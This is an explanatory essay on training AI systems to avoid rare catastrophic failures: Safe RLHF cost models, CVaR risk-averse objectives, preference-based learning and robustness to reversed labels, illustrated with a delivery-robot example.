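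The crowd workers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (62%). From the second of three training rounds onwards, researchers attacked the model and added the successful attacks to its training questions. After the third round, the share of harmful answers on the team's test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Many of the test questions were designed to provoke harm, so these two percentages don't measure how often the model gives harmful answers in normal use.

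Asking raters about harm separately would help with the delivery robot, because they could no longer excuse a close pass by pointing to the early arrival. But the cost model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as the reward model, so it has the same problem with severity. If it gives safe deliveries a cost of −2.94 and crashes +2.94, which fits labellers who are right 95% of the time, the smooth robot's average cost is only 0.006 above that of a robot that never crashes. No practical limit on average cost would separate the two robots, especially since the team's combined cost model misclassified about 14% of test answers.

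The researchers first wanted to require every answer to be safe, but they settled for the average because the stricter rule was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. An average can still protect against rare disasters if the points for each disaster reflect its true harm. If a crash counts for 10,000 points and the limit is an average of 2 points per delivery, the smooth robot breaks the limit with an average of 10, while a robot that crashes once in 10,000 deliveries meets it with an average of 1.

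Later work has mostly tightened the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 method adds a high-confidence guarantee, and a 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Both methods improve the handling of rare harm, but they control the cost model's scores, so they won't correct a cost model that scores a fatal answer only slightly worse than a rude one.

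### Training on the worst cases

A developer can also change what training tries to raise. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. If α is that fraction and F⁻¹(τ) is the outcome that a share τ of cases fall at or below, then

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

In 1,000 deliveries by the smooth robot, the worst 1% consists of one crash at −10,000 points and nine safe trips at 12 points each, for an average of −989 points. The table compares the cautious robot, the smooth one, and a robot that is just as fast but crashes a tenth as often.

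| Cases that count | Cautious robot | Smooth robot (1 crash in 1,000) | Fast robot with 1 crash in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Worst 10% | 10 | −88 | 2 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | −989 | −88 |
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | −10,000 | −989 |

The ordinary average in the first row already ranks the robots correctly, because the table uses the true harm of a crash. The measures in all the other rows reject the fast robot in the last column, which is the best of the three on average. A developer might still have good reason to reject it, for example if a single crash could end the company. Otherwise, CVaR exaggerates a harm that the average already weights properly.

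CVaR does not by itself make up for a penalty that is too mild. With the scores fitted to votes, a crash is worth −2.94, a safe smooth delivery 1.386 and a cautious one 0. The worst 1% of the smooth robot's deliveries then average 0.95, so it still beats the cautious one. It loses only if training uses no more than about the worst 0.3%. For the choice to change at the correct rate of 1 crash in 5,000, the developer would have to use the worst 0.0625%. The developer would need to know how bad a crash is to find that fraction, and it would be wrong for any other kind of failure.

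CVaR also can't penalise an outcome that is missing from the data. If 1,000 deliveries by the smooth robot happen to include no crash, its worst 1%, its worst 0.1% and its average are all 12 points.

CVaR is harder to apply than to compute. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *static* risk, which concerns the total from a whole episode, from *nested* risk, which applies the worst-case calculation again at every step. Nested risk is easier to compute but often makes a policy too cautious. If two consecutive steps each count only their worst 10%, the result can depend on the worst 1% of combinations. Static risk avoids this, but the policy has to keep track of its total so far, and the classic method gives it feedback only at the end. The paper's method spreads that feedback over the episode. It learns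 from numerical rewards, so it depends on someone having set them correctly.

### Risk-averse learning from preferences

Several teams have combined risk aversion with learning from comparisons. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for both static and nested risk, its algorithm's average shortfall from the best risk-averse policy shrinks towards zero as it sees more episodes. For nested risk, part of the upper bound on this shortfall is proportional to the inverse square root of the chance of reaching the least-visited situation. If that situation arises in 1 episode in 1,000, that part of the bound is about 32 times as large as it would be if the situation arose in every episode. The paper also shows that this dependence is unavoidable in some tasks.

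The experiments used a toy problem with four states and a simulated running robot. The smallest fraction used in the toy problem was the worst 5%, which is 50 times the smooth robot's crash rate. A computer produced the preferences from the true reward, so the experiments did not test whether people would have recognised the bad outcomes.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk" in a different sense. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The paper makes that penalty more sensitive to large departures. In tests with small models, using existing preference data and no new human ratings, the method predicted preferences at least about as well as the alternatives in most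 cases, with less drift. Staying close to the original model prevents some new failures, but it also helps to preserve any rare and dangerous behaviour the original model already has.

Risk aversion makes mistakes in the labels more harmful. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied an adversary who secretly reverses some of the comparisons. They prove an upper bound on the total shortfall when training on the worst fraction α of episodes. The main term due to ordinary noise grows in proportion to 1/√α, and the term due to reversed labels grows in proportion to 1/α. Training on the worst 1% instead of the average therefore multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100. The terms grow because an episode among the worst 1% can count 100 times as much as in an ordinary average.

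Their algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve unfamiliar behaviour. In a small simulation with 20 reversed labels in 6,000 episodes, this roughly halved the total shortfall compared with the same method without the weighting. The labels were again synthetic. A rare failure, such as a first crash, is also likely to be unfamiliar, so the algorithm could discount the label a developer most needs.

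None of these three projects tested whether real raters' judgements of a rare catastrophe lead to a safer policy.

### Which combination covers the losses?

The remedies differ in what they repair and what they cost.

| Remedy | What it repairs | Main cost or risk | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure search | Raters see no failures | Needs a simulator or skilled testers | Severity, and failures the search doesn't find |
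| Reweighting | Found failures look too common | Needs the search's selection odds | Severity |
| Sets of episodes | One episode says little about a policy | Far too much footage for very rare failures | Failures missing from the sets |
| Trade-off questions | Votes don't record severity | Answers depend on how people treat small probabilities | Frequency |
| Separate harm labels | Speed competes with danger | Twice as many judgements | Severity, unless raters are asked for it |
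| CVaR | Training gives bad outcomes too little weight | Excess caution and more harm from wrong labels | Outcomes that are missing or scored too mildly |

A developer could make up for most of the losses by combining failure search, reweighting, separate harm labels and trade-off questions. For the smooth robot, the search would reveal that crashes happen when it takes a certain corner fast. Harm labels would identify what happened, reweighted tests would give a crash rate of 1 in 1,000, and trade-off questions would put the penalty for a crash at about 10,000 points. The expected penalty for taking the corner fast is then 10 points, compared with the 2 points it saves.

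The developer can subtract those 10 points every time the robot takes the corner fast, instead of subtracting 10,000 after the rare crash. This avoids the huge, rare penalties that training handles badly. On the reward model's scale, each fast corner is penalised by about 6.9, which is only about five times the 1.386 that raters gave for smoothness. Ordinary comparisons can still teach the robot everything else about driving well.

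The failure predictor from the search could estimate the chance of a crash in many situations, but its estimates would need correcting first. Uesato and colleagues note that it typically overestimates danger because it learned from weaker policies. If it estimated a 1 in 200 chance of a crash at that corner, the penalty would be 50 points instead of 10. The same fivefold error at a safer corner, where the true expected loss was 1 point, would produce a penalty of 5 and stop the robot from saving 2 points' worth of time.

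In this example, too much caution is the smaller mistake. A developer who wrongly rejects the fast robot with 1 crash in 10,000 deliveries and uses the cautious one loses about 1 point per delivery, while one who wrongly chooses the smooth robot over the cautious one loses about 8 points. So when the crash rate or severity is uncertain, it makes sense to lean towards the higher estimate, though not without limit, since a robot that refuses every delivery earns nothing.

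With this combination, CVaR is optional. A developer might add it if averaging understates how bad large losses are, or to protect against a severity estimate that is too low. It can't protect against a failure the search never found, such as a collision with the glass door that the robot's camera doesn't detect. That failure has no label, estimated rate or penalty, so the finished reward still counts the delivery as good until the robot hits the door.
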